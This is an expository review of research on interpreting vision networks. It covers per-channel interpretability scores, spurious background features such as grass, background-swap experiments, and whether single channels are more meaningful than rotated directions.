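Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the human viewers with a program that uses DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

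Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strong and weak reference images, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the strong and weak test photographs. The program calculates $s(q,E)$, the average similarity between a test photograph and a set of reference images. It then measures how much closer each test photograph is to the strong set than to the weak one:

$$\Delta_+=s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-),\qquad \Delta_-=s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)$$

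The probability of a correct choice is

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+-\Delta_-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for zero, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The average of $p$ over 20 such tasks is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

For example, suppose that two images have a similarity of 0.8 if they share a theme and 0.2 if they don't. For a channel that responds only to cats, $\Delta_+$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For a mixed channel whose reference images show five cats and four cars, a test photograph of a cat has an average similarity of 0.53 to the strong set, so $\Delta_+$ is 0.33. If $\Delta_-$ is zero in both cases, the mixture lowers the score, but the program still chooses correctly.

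Across individual units, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human results, close to the 0.82 that Zimmermann and colleagues estimate as the maximum possible given the noise in the human data. They also used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and tested them on 236 people. As predicted, people did much better on the easy units than on random ones, and worst on the hard ones.

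They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. In this larger sample, interpretability also varied with a layer's position and width.

The program predicts which channels people will find easy by comparing only how whole images look, without using a hypothesis about what each channel detects. People may therefore often succeed in the same way, by picking the photograph that looks more like the strong images. The score helps find channels whose top images have little in common, but it can't distinguish a mixed channel from one with an overlooked theme. For example, a map that tracks grass could score low if varied objects in front of the grass dominate DreamSim's similarity measure.

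*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes an earlier automatic index that was used to compare single units with other directions in a layer.

### Do hidden layers contain object detectors?

Choosing the right photograph is easier than naming what a channel detects. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined whether supposed object detectors really are detectors. They recorded the responses of AlexNet units to 721,536 photographs the network had classified correctly, and compared several measures of selectivity.

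One measure, precision, is the share of a unit's 60 strongest images that have the same label. Another, called CCMAS, compares the unit's average activation $\mu_A$ for images of class $A$ with its average $\mu_{\neg A}$ for all other images:

$$\mathrm{CCMAS}=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}$$

Both can be misleading. A unit that responds to one image of a bus and nothing else has a CCMAS of 1 for buses, although it misses every other bus. Gale and colleagues therefore also used measures that count misses and false alarms. One is informedness, the share of a class's images that activate the unit above a threshold minus the share of all other images that do. The table gives their results for a unit in the first fully connected layer that appears to detect Monarch butterflies.

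| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 |
| CCMAS | 0.92 |
| Monarchs among the 60 strongest images | 59 of the 1,241 in the dataset (5%) |
| Monarchs that do not activate the unit at all | 72 (6%) |
| Highest informedness | 0.82 |
| Images above the threshold for highest informedness that are not Monarchs | Over 99% |

The last figure sounds worse than it is, because Monarchs make up less than 0.2% of the photographs. If a unit responded to every Monarch and to only a tenth of the other images, about 98% of the images it responded to would still not be Monarchs. But the actual unit also misses many Monarchs at any threshold strict enough to exclude most other images. Gale and colleagues conclude that it responds to an unknown feature more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

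They also checked units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in GoogLeNet and VGG-16. On average, all of these units responded more strongly to buses than to other images, but at least 40 of the 100 images that activated each unit most strongly were not buses. One GoogLeNet channel, with an IoU of 0.11 for buses, had no buses among its top 100. These tests used different photographs than Network Dissection did and counted only images whose main label was a kind of bus, so a bus in the background of another picture would not have counted.

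A channel can have low selectivity for labels without being mixed. For example, a perfect grass detector would look unselective by all these measures, because ImageNet has no label for grass.

Gale and colleagues synthesised 100 images for each unit and asked people whether the images showed a common object, animal or place. At least 80% of viewers said yes for only 4.3% of the channels in the fifth convolutional layer (about 11 of 256), compared with 59.3% of the output units. When viewers agreed that a fifth-layer channel showed an object, they usually gave it the same name, but that name matched the label of the photograph that activated the channel most strongly in only about a third of cases.

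Participants had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a channel that responded to grassy texture could fail the test. The 4.3% is therefore not an estimate of how many channels have a single theme. In a study by Bau and colleagues, raters looked at photographs and could also accept colours and textures. They found most fifth-layer channels of a scene-trained AlexNet interpretable.

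### Pointing and describing

In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues tested features from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, rather than single channels. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps, along with a synthesised image. They then described the feature in words or clicked where they thought it was active in a single new photograph, so they could not answer by ruling out a second one.

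To score a click, Colin and colleagues compared it with a heat map for the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose heat is no higher than at the clicked point, and $p_\mu$ the same share for a point of average heat. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so a click on a point of average heat scores 0.5 and a click on the hottest point scores 1. If 70% of the pixels are no hotter than average, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75.

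This task can expose a confusion that the choice between two photographs misses. Someone who mistakes a grass feature for a dog feature would click on the dog and score poorly. But someone who thinks the feature responds to green would score as well as someone who thinks it responds to grass, because both would click on the lawn.

Among the 377 participants who passed the checks, the typical score was 86 out of 100 for a transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs and 71 for the foundation model DINOv2. But participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, so their confidence was a poor indicator of how well they understood a feature.

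Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions scored higher. If this also holds for individual features, scenery should be harder to identify than objects because it often covers large areas. But the comparison involves only six models, and the 2023 study found no clear link between the local contrast of a channel's activations and how well people understood the channel. Colin and colleagues also left out features active on more than 10% of all image patches, which may have removed some of the most common kinds of scenery.

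*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar test of descriptions, again for sparse-autoencoder features in vision transformers. A program divides each image into a grid and writes a caption for every square. A language model reads the captions and activations for five strongly activating images and describes what the feature responds to. A language model then uses this description to predict the activations in five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

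Chiaburu and colleagues checked the method in a user study. They found that the usual measures of feature quality, such as sparseness, did not correlate with this score or with one another. For mixed features, predicting activations is a stricter test than choosing between two images. If the description mentions cats but not cars, the model will predict low activations for the squares that show cars, which will lower the score.

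## Changing the background to see what a map follows

If a map's top images show dogs on lawns, changing only the dog or only the lawn can show which one the map responds to. Researchers have altered thousands of photographs in this way and shown that classifiers use backgrounds, but they usually recorded the classifier's final answer, not the response of a single map. A related project, Salient ImageNet, found several hundred cases in which a particular channel helps predict a label by responding to something other than the labelled object.

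### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a map's top images all show different objects on grass, and some of the objects are dogs. The table gives the activation expected under each of four explanations. These predictions are inferred from the explanations and are not experimental results.

| Image shown to the network | Map follows grass | Map follows the colour green | Map mixes several objects | Map mixes grass and dogs |
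|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each object on its original lawn | High | High | High | High |
| Each object on plain grey | Low | Low | High | High for dogs only |
| The lawn with the object removed | High | High | Low | High |
| Each object on sand or a road | Low | Low | High | High for dogs only |
| The lawn alone, recoloured purple | High, perhaps weaker | Low | Low | High, perhaps weaker |
| The lawn alone, still green but with its texture scrambled | Low | High | Low | Low |

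To tell a background-tracking map from a mixture of objects, it is enough to show the objects without the lawn and the lawn without the objects. The altered lawns help to distinguish a response to grass from a response to the cues that accompany it. A map that needs both the colour and the texture would respond weakly to both altered lawns, but it could still be responding to grass.

The test should also include scenery other than grass. Chiaburu and colleagues report data for a sparse-autoencoder feature that scored 5 out of 10 on an image patch captioned as a grassy field and 6 on one captioned as a cloudy sky. Someone who tested only lawns would call this a grass feature, but it may respond to outdoor backgrounds in general, or it may be a mixed feature.

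Cutting and pasting also changes the image in unintended ways. It leaves hard edges, and a dog on plain grey is unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in activation might have little to do with the missing grass. Pasting the dog onto a different lawn controls for this. If the activation stays high there but falls on sand, the pasting did not cause the drop.

### Swapping backgrounds and measuring the classifier

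Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used this kind of control on whole classifiers. They built ImageNet-9 by sorting part of ImageNet into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds, insects and vehicles, with 450 test images each. They then cut out the objects, pasted them onto other backgrounds and recorded how often a classifier still named the right group. The table gives their results for two copies of ResNet-50. Random guessing would score 11%.

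| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine groups only |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only, with a strip of scenery repeated over the object | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background from its own group | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random group | 76.3% | 75.6% |

The ImageNet-trained network lost about 20 points of accuracy when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds. It lost 14 points even when the new background came from the object's own group, so most of the loss reflects the cutting and pasting or the loss of the original scene. Only the remaining 6 points reflect a misleading kind of background. For the network trained on the nine groups, this difference was 14 points. Across all the networks tested, it was 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for the others. Xiao and colleagues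 tried to explain the smaller effect in ImageNet-trained networks by the larger number of labels or training images, but neither accounted for much of it.

Two more of their often-quoted figures need careful reading. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier answer with the background's group. This is a worst-case figure, since one successful background is enough to count an object as vulnerable. The most effective insect background, for example, made a network classify up to 52% of the other objects as insects. They also estimate that classifiers needed the background to get about 35% of images right. This estimate comes from networks trained on the smaller version of the dataset, and it counts every image that a network classified correctly in its original form but incorrectly once the object was pasted onto a random background. The pasting itself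 probably caused some of those errors.

The images without objects still contained some information about the objects, because the covered area reveals the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on these images.

More accurate ImageNet networks were better at guessing the class from the background alone, but also less easily misled by a wrong background. Backgrounds still affect later networks. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on images with captions. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps with an image-completion program and inserted objects from other classes. They ranked each pairing of object and background by how much ten trained classifiers' weights for the inserted object's label differed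 from their weights for the original photograph's label.

Every model's accuracy fell, by 9 to 19 points, between the most similar and the most dissimilar pairings. Six representative models named the removed object from the background alone 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels. The filled-in backgrounds may slightly inflate this figure. Xiao and colleagues had avoided image completion because it might, for instance, fill a gap on a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues reduced this risk by having people supervise the filling.

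The decline also followed a different curve when Bersch and colleagues measured dissimilarity by distance in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Nature scenes mostly lowered accuracy as the mismatch grew, while some backgrounds, more often human surroundings, raised it. A map that follows grass may therefore matter more to a classifier's errors than one that follows office furniture.

These studies show that information about the background affects the final answer, but they don't show that any single map carries it. The information could be spread over hundreds of channels, each of which also responds to objects. A classifier may also detect the object and still give the wrong answer. In one vision transformer, Bersch and colleagues found errors in which many image patches still indicated the correct object even though the final answer was wrong.

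### Salient ImageNet

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) examined single channels to find spurious features. They define spurious features as those that are likely to appear with an object but are not part of it, and core features as those that are always part of the object. They studied 232 ImageNet classes, and Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*.

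The channels come from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. This layer has 2,048 channels. The network averages each channel's map over all positions and passes the averages directly to the final layer, which computes the label scores. The network was trained adversarially, on images with small changes designed to mislead it. Such training tends to make a channel's synthesised images easier to recognise, but the results may not hold for the channels of an ordinary ResNet-50.

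For each class, the procedure was as follows:

1. Collect the training images that the network assigns to class $i$, and compute the average activation $\bar r_j(i)$ of each channel $j$.
2. Multiply this average by the channel's weight for the class, $w_{ij}$, to get its average contribution to the class score:

$$\mathrm{IV}_{ij}=w_{ij}\,\bar r_j(i)$$

3. Keep the five channels with the largest contributions.
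4. For each of these, show crowd workers the five images from the class that activate the channel most. Add heatmaps of where it is active and copies of the images altered to raise its activation.
5. Ask five workers whether the highlighted feature is part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three choose a separate object or the background, count the feature as spurious for that class.

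The altered copies help identify what a channel responds to when its heatmap covers several things. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires. The altered image exaggerated the wires, which indicated that the channel responded to them and not to the cougar.

Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs of class and channel to be spurious and the other 4,370 to be core. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15 classes. The 630 pairs are not a count of background-tracking maps, because some involve separate objects rather than backgrounds, and one channel can appear under several classes (the 5,000 pairs come from 2,048 channels). The 630 also leave out any map that responds to grass but contributes little to every class score.

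To check whether the judgements held beyond the five images, Singla and colleagues took the 260 training images in each class that activated the channel most, about a fifth of the class. They showed workers heatmaps for 15 of these, including the five that activated it least. For 96.48% of the core pairs, most workers said the heatmaps focused on the same feature. The figure was only 86.83% for the spurious pairs, so the labels for 83 of them failed the check. The scenery in these cases may vary more than object parts do, or the channels may respond to more than one thing.

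Even a pair that passes may involve a mixed channel, because workers saw images from only one class at a time. A channel that responds to both grass and car wheels could seem to detect only grass in photographs of cows and only wheels in photographs of cars.

The class also determines whether a feature counts as spurious. Workers judged one channel, which appears to respond to mountains, to be spurious for the Alpine ibex, the marmot and skis, but core for valleys and volcanoes. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), 63.8% of the spurious features were core features for some other class. An object classifier might develop maps for scenery partly because some of its labels, such as "valley", name scenery. ImageNet has no label for grass, however, so this would not directly explain a grass map.

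### Testing the spurious features

Singla and Feizi added random noise to the highlighted pixels to test whether an ordinary ResNet-50 depended on the same regions. They used noise instead of black patches because black patches are rare in training images. The network's accuracy on photographs of drakes was 95.4%. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on the core regions, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature in the 2021 study, noise on a spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one core feature.

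They also compared all core regions with all spurious regions in four ordinary networks, found similar losses and concluded that the networks did not distinguish between them. The 2022 study gives reasons to doubt this conclusion. The two measurements used different sets of images, and the spurious masks sometimes covered much of the object. Singla and colleagues therefore enlarged the core mask and treated everything outside it as spurious. ResNet-50 then lost 7.8 points with noise on the surroundings and 34.6 with noise on the core region. These figures are averages over 985 classes, many of which have no known spurious feature, so they do not rule out a strong dependence on spurious features in classes such as "drake".

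To compare 42 models, Singla and colleagues also had to allow for the fact that some tolerate noise better than others. If $A_C$ is the accuracy with noise on the surroundings, $A_S$ the accuracy with noise on the core region and $\bar a$ the average of the two, their measure of reliance on core features is

$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{A_C-A_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a model with that average. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and vision transformers 0.23, which suggests that transformers rely more on spurious features. Transformer versions of CLIP scored lowest.

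Wang and colleagues got a different result for CLIP using unaltered photographs. They ranked each class's validation images by how strongly they activated the class's spurious channels, then compared the ten highest with the ten lowest. For otters, the highest images show water and the lowest show otters on land. All 89 models did worse without the cue, by 10 to 30 points, but CLIP models did better on the images without it than expected from the trend across the other models. How much a model seems to rely on background can therefore depend on whether one adds noise to photographs or selects different ones. Selection has its own weakness, since an otter on land may also be in an unusual pose.

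The differences between classes were much larger than those between models, and the same classes tended to be affected in every model, with an average correlation of 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the design of the network.

### Three claims about a grass map

Discussions of such results often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a map responds to grass, that the network uses the map to predict a label such as "cow", and that this use causes errors.

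The experiment in the table of predictions would test whether the map responds to grass. Showing that the network uses the map requires tracing the map's contribution to the label score, or changing its activations and seeing whether the answer changes. Showing that this use causes errors requires photographs of cows without grass or grass without cows, such as a cow on a beach or a horse in a meadow.

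A map can respond to something without contributing much to the output. In an image-reconstruction network described in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026), some neurons were selective for speckle, a grainy image noise, yet restoring 36 of them did not improve the reconstruction. Conversely, an intervention can show that a network relies on a neuron without establishing what the neuron encodes, as *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out. If removing a supposed grass map made a classifier miss cows, the map might still be responding to green rather than to grass.

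Salient ImageNet gives fairly direct evidence that the classifier uses the selected channels, because they feed straight into the label scores. The evidence for what those channels respond to depends on the workers' judgement. Background swaps show errors but do not identify a feature map responsible for them. *UNBOX* (2026), which examines classifiers without access to their internal activations, does not identify a map either. It reports that one classifier identifies daisies by the background vegetation rather than the shape of the flower.

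The use of a background cue is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a blurred animal is equally likely to be a cow or a camel, and grass is ten times as common behind cows as behind camels. If the shape and the background are independent pieces of evidence, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid\text{shape, grass})}{P(\text{camel}\mid\text{shape, grass})}=1\times 10=10$$

If cows and camels are equally common and grass is ten times as common behind cows, an animal on grass has a 91% probability of being a cow before its shape is considered. A classifier that ignored the grass would do worse. If the shape is clear and favours a camel by 1,000 to 1, the odds are still 100 to 1 for a camel. Errors arise when the network gives the background too much weight, or when it is used on photographs in which grass is no longer ten times as common behind cows.

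Xiao and colleagues note that people use context in the same way. In one of Singla and colleagues' examples, most of a matchstick was outside the photograph, but the network still identified it from the flame. The same network labelled a fireboat as an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky.

They checked whether spurious features hurt or helped classification in 324 classes by comparing images correctly assigned to each class with images wrongly assigned to it. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, so the spurious features seemed to help. The remaining 223 classes fitted neither pattern.

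### When the background alone is enough

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) set a stricter standard for harm. They call a feature correlated if it often appears with the object, spurious if the classifier has learned to associate it with the label, and harmful if it makes the classifier give the label when the object is absent. For instance, bird feeders are harmful for "hummingbird", because classifiers give that label to photographs of feeders without birds.

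They used combinations of channels instead of single ones. They weighted the channels of the last convolutional layer by their contribution to a label, then found the main directions in which these contributions varied among the label's training images. The label score is a constant plus the sum of these directions' contributions $\alpha_l(x)$. A researcher inspected ten directions per class, which took about 13 hours in all, and a second person checked the results. The two agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

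This is about half the number in Salient ImageNet, largely because the standard was stricter. Salient ImageNet's crowd workers only had to judge that a feature lay outside the object, while Neuhaus and colleagues also required an image synthesised for the direction to show mainly the spurious feature. They argue that the older method also misses some cases. For example, the five most important channels for "hummingbird" did not reveal the bird feeder, although feeders are clearly visible in 15% of the training images.

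To test the features, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that contained the cue but not the object, 75 for each of 100 features. For each classifier, they calculated how often a photograph of the real object received a higher probability for the label than a photograph of the cue alone. A score of 1 would mean that the object's photograph always received the higher probability. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.80 when trained on the usual 1,000 classes and 0.91 when first trained on a larger set of about 21,000. They attribute part of the improvement to the larger set having labels for some of the cues, including bird feeders.

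These scores exaggerate how often such errors occur in practice, because the collection includes only photographs that at least two of four classifiers misclassified. Some of the photographs show bees on a feeder, and the classifiers still labeled them "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the labels. The lack of a suitable label for a feeder therefore doesn't explain all of the errors, even though it makes "hummingbird" a sensible choice for a feeder alone.

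### Intervening on background features

Neuhaus and colleagues also changed the networks. They removed the positive contributions of the directions they had identified as spurious, $S_k$, from the score $f_k$ of each label:

$$f_k^{\text{new}}(x)=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max\big(0,\alpha_l(x)\big)$$

In the adversarially trained ResNet-50 where the features were found, the correction raised the score on the cue-only photographs from 0.63 to 0.76 and lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. This is good evidence that the network used these directions and that they caused some of the errors. In ConvNeXt-L, the same kind of correction raised the score by only 0.016, so most of that network's dependence on the cues remained.

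Wang and colleagues retrained only the final layer of five models on images with weak spurious cues. This narrowed the accuracy gap between images with and without the cue by 10 to 20 points, but lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. The earlier layers did not change, so any maps that responded to scenery such as grass still did, and the final layer only weighted them differently.

Training on swapped backgrounds from the start changes the whole network. Xiao and colleagues used this method to raise accuracy by 17.3 points on objects with random backgrounds, but lost some accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) develops the same approach. In *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations* (Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues, 2023), networks trained on images without backgrounds produced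 more recognisable synthesised images. This does not show that their channels were less mixed, because a mixture of two objects can also be recognisable.

Other interventions target components inside newer models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) reports that removing the parts of CLIP that encode water partly reduces its reliance on water to identify waterbirds. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), Stevens, Chao and colleagues change sparse-autoencoder features to test how they affect a model's output.

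*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) comes closest of these studies to the experiment proposed for the grass map. Augustin and colleagues used an image generator to produce realistic pictures that raised or lowered the activation of channels from Salient ImageNet. This linked sand to a channel that workers had judged spurious for "fiddler crab". The evidence is weaker than it would be from altering only the sand in a fixed photograph, because the generator may change several things at once.

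Programs can now plan such tests. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent that proposes a cue the model may rely on, generates or edits images to test the proposal, and revises it if new images contradict it. The agent found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds.

They also built ten artificial detectors that each depended on two cues. When a detector needed both cues, as with a wooden bench on a beach, the agent found both in 80% of cases. When either cue was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one. A polysemantic channel is like the second kind of detector because either of its features can excite it. An automatic search that found a response to grass might therefore stop and report that the map tracks the background, even if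 the channel also responded to something else.

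## Comparing single channels with other directions, and removing them

Explaining a layer one channel at a time assumes the network stores its features in single channels. But each later filter takes a weighted sum of all the channels, so a feature could equally well be a mixture of them. Researchers have tested the assumption by comparing channels with random mixtures, and by removing channels to see what the network can no longer recognise. In many classifiers, single channels match human concepts far better than random mixtures do, and removing a few can ruin recognition of a particular class. Most concepts still involve several channels, and neither test shows that a channel has only one meaning.

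### Random mixtures with coherent top images

At each position in an image, a layer with 256 channels produces 256 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per channel. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of channels. A single channel is the direction with a weight of 1 on that channel and 0 on the others.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether single units are easier to interpret than random directions. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, the activation along a direction $v$ is

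$$\langle \phi(x),v\rangle=\sum_k v_k\,\phi_k(x)$$

They collected the images with the highest values for single units and for random directions $v$, both in a network that classifies handwritten digits and in AlexNet. The top images for each unit or random direction looked alike. One random direction in the digit network, for instance, favoured digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space as a whole.

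Szegedy and colleagues judged the likeness by eye from a few rows of images, without counting themes or asking independent raters. A random direction might also have coherent top images simply because photographs of one kind, such as dog faces, produce similar activations across the whole layer. If one of them scores high on a random mixture, the others probably will too. The experiment shows that coherent top images are weak evidence that a channel is special, but it cannot show that random directions are as meaningful as channels over the full range of images. They acknowledge that it does not explain behaviour on other inputs.

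### Rotating a layer

In their longer paper on Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues tested the same claim with labelled images. Replacing the channels with random mixtures of them should reduce the number of concept detectors if training aligns concepts with single channels, but leave it about the same if any direction is as good as any other.

They replaced the channels by rotating the layer, which means choosing a new set of perpendicular axes while keeping all distances between points the same. Take a layer with one channel for grass, $g$, and one for dogs, $d$. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new channels:

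$$n_1=\frac{g+d}{\sqrt2},\qquad n_2=\frac{g-d}{\sqrt2}$$

An empty lawn, with $g=1$ and $d=0$, now gives 0.71 on both new channels. A dog indoors, with $g=0$ and $d=1$, gives 0.71 and −0.71. The first new channel responds equally to grass and dogs, so the rotation has turned two monosemantic channels into a mixed one. No information is lost, because $g$ and $d$ can still be calculated from $n_1$ and $n_2$.

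Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 fifth-layer channels of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and it fell less with smaller rotations. They then repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number fell in both.

The rotation did not reduce the network's ability to classify. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output, $h$ the rest of the network and $Q$ the rotation, then undoing the rotation before the next layer gives exactly the original answer:

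$$h\big(Q^{\mathsf T}\,Q f(x)\big)=h\big(f(x)\big)$$

A network can also learn to use a rotated layer. Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of an AlexNet that had 50.3% accuracy and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one.

Their examples help explain why Szegedy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images of a random mixture looked highly consistent, but the mixture scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single channel. Someone who saw only the top images would have missed the difference.

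The experiment compares channels with random mixtures, not with the best possible mixtures. It also does not show that the original channels were monosemantic, because Network Dissection reports only the best label for each.

### Why a rectifier favours the channels

In a network without rectifiers, nothing would distinguish the channels from other directions. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers the simple case of two layers with no activation function. If their weights are $W_1$ and $W_2$, any rotation can be absorbed into them:

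$$W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{\mathsf T})(QW_1)x$$

The rotated network gives the same output for every image, so training has no reason to prefer one set of axes.

A rectifier breaks this symmetry because it acts on each channel separately. Suppose two channels have the values (1, −1) for one image and (1, −3) for another. Rectification turns both pairs into (1, 0). If the 45-degree rotation comes first, the pairs become (0, 1.41) and (−1.41, 2.83), and rectification then gives (0, 1.41) and (0, 2.83). No later calculation could produce both of these results from (1, 0), so the rotated network computes something different from the original.

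Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly which changes can pass through a rectifier. An invertible matrix $A$ qualifies if some matrix $B$ satisfies

$$\max(0,Ax)=B\,\max(0,x)\quad\text{for all }x$$

The only such matrices reorder the channels and multiply each by a positive number. Both operations leave the channels themselves intact.

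*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a set of axes privileged if features have an incentive to align with them. A rectifier can provide this incentive because it can cut off weak evidence for grass without affecting the evidence for dogs only if the two have separate channels. The paper also stresses that, despite this incentive, features in a layer with privileged axes often do not align with them.

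Godfrey and colleagues tested the role of the rectifier by repeating the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. A standard ResNet-50 adds each block's input to its output and then rectifies the sum. Rotating the rectified sum reduced the number of interpretable channels, as in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 they trained without that final rectifier, rotation made no difference to the number. In a ConvNeXt, which also lacks the final rectifier, the number rose. Before rotation, both networks without this rectifier had far fewer interpretable channels than the standard ResNet-50.

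Batch normalisation can also weaken the alignment. Zhou and colleagues found many fewer concept detectors in an AlexNet with it than in one without, although the normalised network was slightly more accurate (50.5% compared with about 50%). They suspect that normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training.

### Whether the axes are special in newer networks

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests the effect of activation functions more directly, by introducing functions that favour axes other than the channels. After training, the activations clustered around the new axes rather than the channels. The paper concludes that channels appear special solely because the activation function acts on each one separately.

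Another approach tests whether separately trained networks arrive at the same axes. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) study this in both brains and artificial networks in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. According to de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, a 2026 study led by Khosla found that the units of vision networks match those of other systems better than randomly rotated axes do. The method pairs each unit in one system with its most correlated unit in another, then measures the correlation on new inputs. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating one system would not lower this correlation.

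An axis can show this kind of agreement without having a clear meaning. De Varda and colleagues distinguish axes that recur across systems from axes that align with an interpretable feature. They also point out that a polysemantic unit can still carry more specific information than a random mixture. In principle, a channel that responds to both cats and cars could recur across many networks, which would make its axis special even though the channel is mixed.

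There is some disagreement about what causes privileged axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) derives them from the constraints of the task. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that they improve performance when the network has constraints such as a nonlinear activation function. The task alone is unlikely to explain them, because Godfrey and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 that learned the same task, and only the one with the final rectifier lost interpretable channels under rotation.

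Single channels are a reasonable starting point for explaining a classifier if they are taken directly after a rectifier. In a layer such as ConvNeXt's block output, there is little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than other directions.

### Concepts that need several channels

Even where channels beat random mixtures, a well-chosen mixture may do better still. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for the best mixture for each concept in the Broden dataset, mostly using an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. To predict which pixels show a concept, they first marked the positions where each channel $k$ exceeded its threshold $T_k$, set as in Network Dissection. They then learned a weight $w_k$ for each channel from labelled images:

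$$M(x;w)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf 1\big[A_k(x)>T_k\big]\Big)$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the channel's map, the bracket is 1 where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A prediction above 0.5 counts as a detection of the concept.

On new images, mixtures of fifth-layer channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of the 682 concepts with pixel labels. When the task was only to say whether an image contained the concept, the figure was 88.1%. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples or very small objects, for which the weights were hard to learn.

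In the fifth layer, performance at marking pixels peaked with about 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Single channels also missed the concept entirely in many images. Even the best channel for "dog" did not overlap the dog at all in many photographs, often because its activation never passed the threshold.

The result shows only that one channel rarely covers a whole concept. Each channel could still have a single meaning. For example, a dog could activate separate channels for ears, snouts and fur, and a good dog detector would combine them.

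Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts shared the same best channel. In the first layer, about 15% of the channels were the best choice for at least 20 concepts each. Some sharing is unavoidable when there are more concepts than channels, and some occurs because the concepts have something in common. One fifth-layer channel, for example, appears to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

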